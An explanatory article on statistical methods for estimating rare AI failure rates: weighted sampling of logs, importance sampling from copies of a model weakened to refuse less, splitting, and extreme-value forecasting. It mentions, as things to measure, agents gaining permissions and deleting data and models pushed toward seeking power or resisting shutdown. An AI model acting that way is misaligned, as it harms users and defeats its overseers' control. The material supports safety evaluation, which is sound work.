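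*Multiple-frame sampling* combines an incomplete list of likely cases with a sample of the whole population. To study deaf people in Washington in the 1960s, researchers compiled a list from schools, organisations and other sources, and tried to include everyone on it. They also sampled one in 120 of the general population to find deaf people who were not on the list. A developer could similarly grade half of the conversations that users complained about and one in 1,000 of all conversations. Conversations with complaints could be selected either way, so the developer has to account for both chances when calculating their weights, or it will count those conversations too heavily.

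Some survey methods don't transfer well to conversation logs. *Multiplicity sampling* asks people about their relatives or neighbours, which has no equivalent for logged conversations. In *snowball sampling*, researchers ask each member of a rare group to name others. The nearest equivalent is to search logs for conversations that resemble known failures. Like red teaming, this can uncover more failures but can't provide a failure rate.

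Disproportionate sampling can also be less useful for studying a slice in depth. In *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, Kalton and Chen (2014) calculated how much a survey of Black Americans would gain in precision by oversampling areas where more of them live. If a full interview costs the same as a screening question, the variance falls by 43.7%. If the interview costs 20 times as much, the variance falls by only 5.7%, and out-of-date population figures could make the survey less precise than one without oversampling. When screening is relatively cheap, researchers can afford to look for Black respondents in every area, and unequal weights only make the expensive interviews less informative.

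The same would happen if a developer wanted clinicians to grade answers to suicidal users. If a classifier can identify these users cheaply and reliably, the developer should usually screen a large random sample and give the clinicians the same fraction of the conversations it finds in each part of traffic. Kalton and Chen found that oversampling remains useful for very rare groups, reducing the variance for American Indians and Alaska Natives by 25.9% at the same cost ratio of 20.

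### Giving each case its own probability

Strata are convenient, but an evaluator can also give each case a different chance of selection. If case i enters the sample with a known probability πᵢ, the *Horvitz–Thompson estimate* of the total number of failures is:

Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum runs over the sampled cases, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failing case with a one-in-50 chance of selection adds 50 to the estimate one time in 50 and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1, the correct contribution for one failure. The multiplier 1/πᵢ is the *sampling weight*. In the example with ten million conversations, the weight is about 32 for a flagged conversation and 1,433 for an unflagged one. The weight is undefined for a case with no chance of selection, because it would be 1/0.

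The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimate* is for samples in which the same case can come up more than once. If pᵢ is the chance of picking case i on each of m draws, the estimated total is:

(1/m) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

YouTube was using such weights by 2019 to estimate how many of its videos broke its rules. According to Liu, an estimate to within 20% requires roughly 100 violations in the sample, but random samples often contained none for the rarer rules. YouTube therefore used a classifier's risk score to choose videos, sampling them in proportion to the square root of the expected violation rate. This more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the confidence interval over 30% narrower.

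Liu also warns that if past samples contained no violations among low-scoring videos, a simple calculation sets their expected violation rate to zero, and nobody samples them again. *Defensive sampling* avoids this by choosing a fixed share of the sample, typically between 10% and 50%, without using risk scores. If the share is 10%, no video can count more than ten times as much as it would in an ordinary random sample.

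### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used a similar system daily for more than a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the system estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. A violating image with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

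The system gives every item a selection weight:

weight = views × (risk score + floor)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing models for detecting harmful content. The floor is a small positive number, so even an item with a score near zero can be selected. New items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that they aren't missed. Pinterest then draws between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe, with each item's chance of selection proportional to its weight.

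A language model labels each sampled item as breaking the policy or not, and people check some of the labels. The risk score affects only which items the model labels, not the labels themselves. The model's mistakes can seriously distort the measured rate when violations are rare, but that is a separate problem from sampling.

To undo the oversampling, Pinterest divides each item's views by its chance of selection. It then divides the total for violating items by the total for all sampled items:

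estimated share = Σ(views × violation / chance) / Σ(views / chance)

Since the chance of selection is proportional to views times risk score, the views cancel out, and each sampled item gets a weight of 1 divided by its risk score. Suppose a sample contains 600 items with a score of 0.5 and 400 with a score of 0.02, and the floor is small enough to ignore. The high-scoring items each have a weight of 2 and the others each have a weight of 50, for a total of 21,200. If 60 high-scoring items and one low-scoring item are violations, their total weight is 120 + 50 = 170. The estimated rate is 170/21,200, or 0.8%, although 6.1% of the sampled items are violations. Without the low-scoring violation, the estimate would be 0.57%.

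This sensitivity to a few items is the main risk of unequal weights. Pinterest monitors it with a formula for effective sample size named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa²

Here a is each item's weight. If all the weights are equal, the result is the actual number of items. In the example above, it is 21,200² / (600 × 2² + 400 × 50²), or about 448, compared with 1,000 actual items.

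Kish's formula gives the effective sample size a weighted test would have if the classifier's flags had nothing to do with failures, so it can understate the precision of a well-designed sample. For the earlier test with 3,090 flagged and 6,910 unflagged conversations, it gives about 7,050, even though that test was as precise as a random sample of 102,000.

Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to test how strongly sampling should favour risky items. They sampled 10,000 items from a set of 300,000 in which 0.5% were violations, and raised the risk score to various powers before calculating the weights. A power of 0 ignores the score, and Pinterest's real system uses a power of 1. Moving from 0 to 1 raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. A power of 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size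 fell to 8% of the actual sample size. With a power of 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1 because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

Pinterest therefore recommends testing the system for a few days with and without risk scores, then oversampling risky items only as much as needed to find enough violations. In real use, the scores increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.4 times, depending on the policy. Pinterest keeps the actual violation rates secret, so outsiders can't check how precise its estimates are. By its own calculations, it can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in a violation rate.

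Risk scores get worse as content changes. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline in the scores' quality, the estimates stayed unbiased but the confidence interval became 63% wider. The share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, but the effective sample size hardly changed because the weights were no more uneven than before. Pinterest therefore tracks the number of violations as well as the effective sample size. When it updates the risk model, it also calculates the results with both the old and new scores. The two results should differ only by sampling error.

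The floor prevents bias, but it doesn't limit the weights as well as YouTube's defensive sampling does. The simulation used a floor of one in a million, so an item with a score near zero would almost never be sampled, but if it were and turned out to be a violation, its weight could dominate the estimate. An AI evaluator would be safer drawing a fixed share of the sample uniformly at random.

Pinterest also uses the same sample to estimate violation rates for different groups of views. For each sampled item, it stores view counts broken down by factors such as country and whether the view came from search or the home page. To estimate the violation rate in one country, it repeats the calculation with only that country's views. Staff can then investigate a sudden rise without collecting a new sample.

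An AI developer could apply the same method to its logs. Each conversation happens only once, so its weight would be the risk score plus the floor. For a set of standard prompts, the number of times users send each prompt would replace the number of views. The developer could then use the same graded sample to compare failure rates by language, country or conversation length.

Small groups would still have too few cases. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), about a related system at Pinterest, notes that most items have low risk scores, so a sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than 200 items in each of the higher score ranges. A language that accounts for 0.1% of a chatbot's conversations would get about ten cases in such a sample, unless the classifier gave its conversations higher scores than others. The developer would have to make the language its own stratum and decide in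 advance how many of its conversations to grade.

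## How does importance sampling measure a failure too rare to see?

Stratified sampling selects from cases that already exist, such as logged conversations. It can't help with a model that answers one common question badly once in 100,000 tries, because every try starts from the same input, leaving nothing to sort into strata. *Importance sampling* applies the same kind of reweighting to answers that nobody has generated yet. The evaluator draws answers from a source that fails often, called the *proposal distribution* or proposal, then multiplies each failure by a weight that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the model under test. For language models, the proposal is usually a modified copy of the model under test.

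### The estimate and the ideal proposal

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability P is a sum over all possible answers:

P = Σ p(x)h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

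The second sum is the average value of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw n answers from the proposal and calculate:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

This estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. The weights are easy to calculate for language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer under each model.

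Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 answers. The proposal fails 10% of the time and makes every failing answer 10,000 times likelier, so each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the proposal will contain about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. When all failures have the same weight and the proposal fails at rate r, the standard error as a share of the true probability is:

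√((1 − r)/(rn))

Here that is 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 11 million answers to be as precise.

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model:

q*(x) = p(x)h(x)/P

Every answer would then have a weight of exactly P, the failure probability, so a single answer would be enough to measure it. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing P, but it shows that a good proposal should fail often and produce the same mix of failures as the original model.

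### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 5 in a million. The proposal produces the first kind 10% of the time and the second only once in a million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers will contain about 100 failures of the first kind and, 99.9% of the time, none of the second. The true failure probability is 10 in a million, but the evaluator will report about 5 in a million, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1 to 5.9.

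The estimate is still correct on average, but only because rare, very large overestimates offset the usual underestimates. About one test in 1,000 includes a failure of the second kind. Its weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 0.5%, which is 500 times too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem *under-coverage*. They divide the variance of the estimate into two parts:

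variance = (P²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first part is large when the proposal rarely fails. The second depends on D, which measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the original model's. When every failure has the same weight, D is 0. In the example with two kinds of failure, D is about 25,000 and the true standard error is about 1,600% of the failure probability, but the evaluator would calculate 9.5%. Plain sampling would be more precise with the same number of answers.

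The evaluator can't tell from the sample that anything is wrong. The 100 failures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100, the highest possible. As Yang and colleagues point out, the weights of the failures in a sample can't show that others are missing.

Defensive sampling, with a tenth of the answers drawn from the original model, would cap every weight at 10. But the original model produces the second kind of failure only 5 times in a million, so a test of 1,000 answers would still almost certainly miss it.

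### Early work on very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used models with one, two and four layers, compared with 12 in GPT-2 Small, from 2019. They gave these models random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice to come next. The models always picked their top choice, so a failure was rare only because few inputs triggered it.

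The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true values, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random strings of each type. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

One of Wu and Hilton's proposal distributions made tokens more common if they tended to raise the target's score. Another used a random walk through possible strings, so it could also exploit combinations of tokens. They compared these with a method that records the model's internal state for each random input, splits each state into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. About 65,000 real states yield some four billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token, without ever looking for an input that triggers it.

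Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still argued for more work on methods like the second, because importance sampling has to find real inputs that cause the failure. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message contains a secret 20-character password. An evaluator who doesn't know the password will almost certainly build a proposal that never produces it, and estimate the failure probability as zero. Red teaming would miss this failure for the same reason.

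### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models and to failures that occur by chance in a small fraction of a model's outputs. Each estimate is for one fixed request. For the proposal, they use a copy of the model and weaken its tendency to refuse by changing its internal activity as it writes.

A stronger change makes the copy fail more often but also makes its answers less like the original's, so the weights become more uneven. Two other settings keep the copy close to the original. The researchers can mix some of the original model's probabilities into each choice of token, and they can let the original model take over after a set number of tokens. After the switch, the two probabilities for each token are identical, so only the tokens before it affect the answer's weight. The researchers tried random combinations of these settings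 on a tenth of the requests, chose the one closest to the ideal proposal, and used it for all the requests.

They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They compared estimates from 1,000 answers by the copy with plain estimates from 10,000 answers by the original. Importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original would contain no failure 95% of the time. The method helped more with sycophancy than with made-up facts, which were more common in their test.

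This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. At a probability of one in 10,000, even 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one failure on average, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which they found none. Their estimates for the request about gender, one in seven million for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, therefore depend on importance sampling alone.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate on that request was exactly zero because the method found no failure to reweight. The model may be safe, or the proposal may have missed its failures. For one rewording of the request, the estimate was 14%.

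### Training a copy to fail in more ways

Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build their proposal and choose its settings, but there may be no known examples of a very rare failure. Yang and colleagues instead train the copy. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adjusts the copy's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in small steps with two aims.

The first aim is to make the failure more common. Almost no answers fail at the start, so the researchers use a substitute score that also gives useful feedback on answers that don't fail. If the "failure" is a certain word appearing in a story, for example, the score can be based on the probability the copy assigns to that word at each step, even when it picks a different word.

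The second aim is to stop the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail. Yang and colleagues do this by penalising the copy for making any token much likelier than the original model does, which is an excess that shows up in the samples. They strengthen the penalty when the weights become too uneven and relax it when the weights are more even than necessary. Penalising D directly doesn't work well, because the largest contributions to D come from failures that the copy almost never produces. A batch of samples will usually miss these failures, so D looks small when it is large.

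The researchers tested the method on 319 events and two models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion parameters). In most of the events, a particular word appeared in a short continuation of a prompt such as "Once upon a time". These events are harmless, but their probabilities can be checked very precisely. At each step of a story, the model assigns some probability to the target word. Adding up those probabilities until the word first appears gives an estimate that is correct on average, and even stories without the word contribute to it. The researchers could therefore verify probabilities as low as one in a billion.

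The table shows how many samples GPT-2 Small needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. The last column also accounts for training the copy.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples from the trained copy | Total saving in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word within 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
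| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times the cost) |

The method is worthwhile only for very rare events, because training a copy takes the same amount of compute however common the event is. The savings also shrink when the event can happen in more ways. Three words can appear in six orders, and the copy has to cover all of them. A model can give dangerous medical advice in far more than six ways, so the 949-fold saving is a poor guide to what evaluators could expect for real harms.

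The substitute score is also harder to design for real harms. Yang and colleagues imagine an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A score that rewarded any delete command would be acceptable, because this failure always includes one. The copy would waste some samples on delete commands that fail for lack of permission, but the judge would count those as harmless. A score that rewarded only one of several delete commands would be much worse, because the copy would learn to use that command and might almost never use the others. The penalty can't recover failures that the score misses, so Iterative Unalignment reduces under-coverage among the kinds of failure its designers have thought of.

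### Reaching a failure in stages

*Splitting* approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare stages. It needs a score s that measures how close a case is to failing, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, the last of which marks failure. The failure probability is then a product:

P = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ Lₖ, given s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 might require a case to pass five thresholds in turn, with a one-in-ten chance of passing each. The evaluator draws 1,000 cases, keeps the 100 or so that pass the first threshold, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The evaluator then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the threshold, and repeats the process with the next threshold.

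After five stages, the evaluator has used 5,000 cases. If the copies at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 21% of the true probability. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million cases to be equally precise. In practice, copies of the same case stay somewhat alike, so the estimate is less precise than this.

Randomly changing text is difficult because replacing one word can turn a sentence into nonsense. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by changing the model's internal state instead. In the small models that Wu and Hilton used, the state just before the output is a list of 512 numbers, which can change by tiny amounts. Parulekar and Liu fit a probability distribution to the states that ordinary inputs produce, then use splitting to explore the extremes of that distribution. They score each state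 by the gap between the model's score for the target token and its score for its top choice. The model outputs the target when this gap closes.

On Wu and Hilton's test set, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. The method that recombines internal states never had this problem, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates were centred closer to the truth but were more scattered, and some were far too low.

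Splitting has its own source of bias here, because the fitted distribution is only an approximation. Some of the extreme states splitting reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The evidence comes only from models with up to four layers, and only from random strings and single tokens. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates should not be used as safety guarantees.

### Should an underestimate count as worse?

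Which of these methods is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a failure than to overestimate it. If a developer thinks a dangerous failure is ten times rarer than it is, it may release a model that it should have held back. If it thinks the failure is ten times more common, it may waste time on extra checks. Parulekar and Liu therefore score estimates with a formula that lets evaluators choose how heavily to penalise each kind of error. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, the penalty is:

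∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = P to t = P̂

The setting α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low get almost the same penalty, and higher values penalize underestimates more. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The researchers also rescale the penalties by a power of P to compare errors fairly across probabilities of different sizes.

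With α at 2 and ε at 0, the rescaled penalty is the one that Wu and Hilton used:

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, which Wu and Hilton avoided by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real evaluation.

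Suppose one method's estimates are ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half, while another's are always 12 times too high. When α is 1.5, the first method has the lower average penalty (3.0 versus 3.5), but when α is 2, the second does (1.6 versus 4.1).

The same reversal happened in the experiment. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did better than the method that recombines internal states on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, the recombining method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

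Squared relative error, a common measure of accuracy, penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. An estimate of zero gets a penalty of 1, but an estimate ten times too high gets 81. Yang and colleagues found that their estimates were worst for a token with a probability of about one in 10 billion, and these were mostly far too low. Yet on this measure, that token showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling. They use the ratio between the estimate and the true value instead, so an error by a factor of ten counts the same in either direction.

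Penalizing underestimates more than overestimates makes sense for catastrophic failures. But a developer shouldn't treat estimates from a method that usually overestimates as upper bounds, because nobody knows whether the method would overestimate on a different model or kind of failure.

### Splitting answers as the model writes them

Splitting can also work on unfinished answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method long used to simulate molecules. The method needs no separate proposal because the original model writes every token.

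The evaluator starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, the evaluator groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then gives each group about the same number of continuations. To do this, the evaluator copies answers in a small, risky group and drops some from a large, ordinary group.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look risky. Each answer starts with a weight of 0.001, so the risky group has a total weight of 0.01. The evaluator expands this group to 500 answers, each with a weight of 0.00002, and reduces the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. If 50 of the risky answers and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it less precise.

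Liu and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model that writes children's stories. They counted a story as a failure if an automatic classifier rated it as highly toxic, which happened about 12 times in a million for one prompt. They gave each method 14,336 samples per estimate and repeated each estimate about 40 times. The last column of the table shows how many times as many samples plain sampling would need to match each method's precision. Liu and colleagues report this figure for their own method, while the figure for Angell and colleagues' method is calculated from the spread of its estimates.

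| Method | Share of samples that failed | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, grouping first by the model's internal state and later by toxicity score | 77% | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouping by toxicity score only | 97% | 0.4 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 45% | 0.6 |

Nearly all the stories from the second version failed, but its estimate was less precise than plain sampling's. An early toxicity score is a weak predictor of how a story will end, so the method may drop beginnings that would have led to failure and make many copies of a few others. The model's internal state was a better early predictor. Angell and colleagues' method also did worse than plain sampling here, though its designers might have tuned it better.

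These comparisons are rough because Liu and colleagues' reference value comes from only 13 failures in about a million ordinary stories, so it could easily be off by a quarter. A saving of about half is also small compared with those Yang and colleagues report, but it requires no training, and the two tests used different events.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. On a request for disinformation, which had a failure rate of 2.6%, Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference than Angell and colleagues' method, but its estimates varied about as much as those from 1,024 ordinary answers would have. It seemed to help on a request about illegal goods, which had a failure rate of 0.25%. Its estimates there varied less than half as much as those from ordinary answers would have, though this is based on only five runs.

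Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true failure probability from 44 to 289 in a million. They then recalculated every method's estimate from its existing samples. The best versions of Weighted Ensemble were within about 2% of the reference. Angell and colleagues' method gave 121 in a million, less than half the reference value, because its proposal targeted the original, narrower set of failures and under-covered the new ones. Developers often revise their rules about what counts as harmful, so they would benefit from samples they can reuse.

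### Access, judges and long runs

Angell and colleagues need access to the model's parameters to build their proposal, as do Yang and colleagues. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to open-weight models, but outside evaluators of a closed model usually don't. Weighted Ensemble can work without it if the evaluator can have the model continue unfinished answers and groups them by a score of the text alone. However, this version did worse than plain sampling in the story test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a form of splitting for models whose internal workings the evaluator can't see. The method uses the product formula with increasingly severe events and chooses the thresholds as it goes.

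Every method depends on its judge, but importance sampling can magnify the judge's mistakes. In the first example, where the proposal fails 10% of the time, the other 90% of its answers have an average weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags one of them in a sample of 1,000, the estimate rises by 0.11 percentage points, to more than 100 times the true failure probability. A missed failure lowers the estimate by only about 1%. Evaluators should have a person check the flagged answers with the largest weights, since there may be only a few.

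Importance sampling works less well on long outputs because an answer's weight is the product of one factor per token. Suppose each factor typically differs from 1 by about 10%, independently of the others. For answers of 100 tokens, the effective sample size is about 37% of the actual sample size. For answers of 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.005%, so a single answer would dominate the estimate in almost any sample.

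Mixing in the original model's probabilities at each token doesn't solve this. If they make up a tenth of the mixture, each token's factor is at most 10, but the product over 100 tokens could still be as large as 10¹⁰⁰. Switching to the original model after the first few tokens helps, because the remaining factors all equal 1, but only if those first tokens largely determine whether the answer will fail.

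Yang and colleagues present their method as a way to assess agents, but their longest test outputs were 50 tokens, and an agent may write many thousands in one task. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations, in which a simulated user replies to the copy and the evaluator multiplies the weights of all the model's turns. The user's probabilities cancel out because the simulated user behaves the same way with either model. Angell and colleagues haven't tested the formula, and the product would vary more between conversations with every added turn.

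Splitting doesn't need these products, so it may be more suitable for long tasks. An evaluator could pause an agent after each action and copy the runs that look most dangerous. But copying a run also means copying its files, web pages and other surroundings, which is feasible in a simulated environment but mostly impossible if the agent has already emailed a real person. The evaluator also needs a sign of danger that appears well before the failure.

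### Is it safe to cause so many failures?

A test that makes severe failures common could do harm. If the failure is giving working instructions for a weapon, the evaluator ends up with a collection of those instructions. If the failure is a destructive action by an agent, a mistake in isolating the test could let the action affect real systems.

Importance sampling doesn't necessarily produce more failures than plain sampling of the same precision. In the first example, it produces about 100 failures in 1,000 answers, while plain sampling would produce about 111 in 11 million. But almost nobody would pay for 11 million answers, so in practice importance sampling will lead evaluators to produce failures they would otherwise never have seen.

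The modified copy is a greater concern because a developer that trains or steers its best model to fail now has a version that fails on demand, which someone could steal or misuse. The copy adds little risk if the model is open-weight, because outsiders can already modify it themselves. If the model is closed and has dangerous abilities, the copy may be more dangerous than anything the test could measure. Weighted Ensemble doesn't create such a copy, though it still produces harmful answers.

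Developers can reduce these risks by running the test on isolated computers with simulated tools, restricting access to the copy and deleting harmful answers once the judge has graded them. They can also measure an earlier step, such as an agent's attempt to gain permissions that it shouldn't have, and stop the run there. For the most dangerous failures, this may be the only measurement worth the risk. It estimates the probability of the attempt, which is at least as high as the probability of the full failure if the failure requires the attempt.

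## Can the worst failures in deployment be forecast from a small test?

Importance sampling and splitting measure rare failures by producing more of them. Jones and colleagues instead try to forecast failures from a test that may contain none. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Their forecast starts from p, the probability that a given query produces a failure, which differs between queries even when none has failed yet. If p rises steadily towards the riskiest queries in a test of 1,000, extending that trend may predict p for the riskiest of 100,000.

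### Extending a line

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every query in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Rank the scores and give each one a rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score belongs to the one-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest to the one-in-100 query.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of rarity. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score there back into a probability.

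Suppose the one-in-100 query has a p of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of one in 100,000. The line through these two points gives the last two rows of the table:

| Rarity of the query | p | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | −2.44 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.8 in 100,000 | 9.6 | −2.26 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 in 10,000 | 8.0 | −2.08 |

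Each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by 0.18, which shrinks −log p by a sixth.

The evaluator can use the line to make three forecasts. *Worst-query risk* is the highest p among all the queries in a deployment, which in the example is about 0.034% for 100,000 queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold. The evaluator finds it from the rarity at which the line reaches that threshold, which is about one query in 630,000 for a threshold of one in 1,000. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer. Estimating it requires a simulation, in which the evaluator draws a value of p for each deployment query, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for queries rarer than any in the test. In the example, the riskiest 1,000 of 100,000 queries have a combined chance of about 0.6% of producing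 a failure, 17 times the chance for the worst query alone.

Jones and colleagues have two reasons to expect a straight line. The first is a theorem from extreme value theory that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The second is an analogy with training, which they use to choose this pattern over the other two. A model's errors fall along a similar line as developers spend more computing power on training. Trying more queries is also a kind of search, so the highest score might improve in the same way. These reasons make a straight line plausible but don't prove that any particular model will follow one.

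Extending the line to rarer queries magnifies small measurement errors. If the true p of the one-in-1,000 query were twice the measured value, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query would be about four times as high. For the one-in-a-billion query, the original line gives 2%, but doubling or halving the one-in-1,000 measurement changes that to 8% or 0.3%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

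For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer to each question. They then divided the queries at random into small test sets and large "deployment" sets to check each forecast. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

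The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the scores. The simpler method does badly because typical queries mostly determine the shape of the fitted curve.

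Some forecasts were far off. The average error, measured on a log scale, was a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error this large would make no practical difference, but a developer can't know that in advance. Larger tests reduced the average error, from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000.

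Forecasts of behaviour frequency were better. They were off by a factor of six on average, compared with about 4,500 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts of aggregate risk, for up to 500,000 queries, were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with about 330 for the log-normal fit.

They also tried a setting without attackers. Companies often give a model standing instructions, for example to act as a health assistant, and some instructions might make it more likely to seek power or resist being shut down. The team generated about 100,000 sets of instructions and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the bad option in two-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 and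 0.18. Answers to two-choice questions may also be poor predictors of what a model does when it can act freely.

A deployment of 90,000 queries is still tiny. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six factors of ten, compared with about two for 90,000. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

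Ten scores are also too few to establish that the line is straight. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied a related measurement, the tail index, which describes how quickly extreme values thin out. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 of which scored above the cut-off for extreme toxicity, adding noise to a model seemed to raise its index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot results had passed a standard test of fit. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models' indices would take about 1,570 scores above the cut-off for each model.

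Jones and colleagues avoid some of this noise by assuming the shape of the tail instead of estimating it. Zhou's results give that assumption some support, though they are based on toxicity scores for single answers, not values of p. Raw toxicity scores can't exceed 1, and this ceiling made the tails look very heavy. On a scale without a ceiling, the index was close to zero for most of the four models, as the Gumbel pattern requires.

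### Which probability did they forecast?

An accurate forecast is of little use if it predicts the wrong quantity, and p is hard to measure. To forecast worst-query risk and aggregate risk for dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model would reply with one fixed sentence containing a harmful answer. A computer can calculate this probability in one step, without generating any answers, but it leaves out every other wording the model could use to give the same information.

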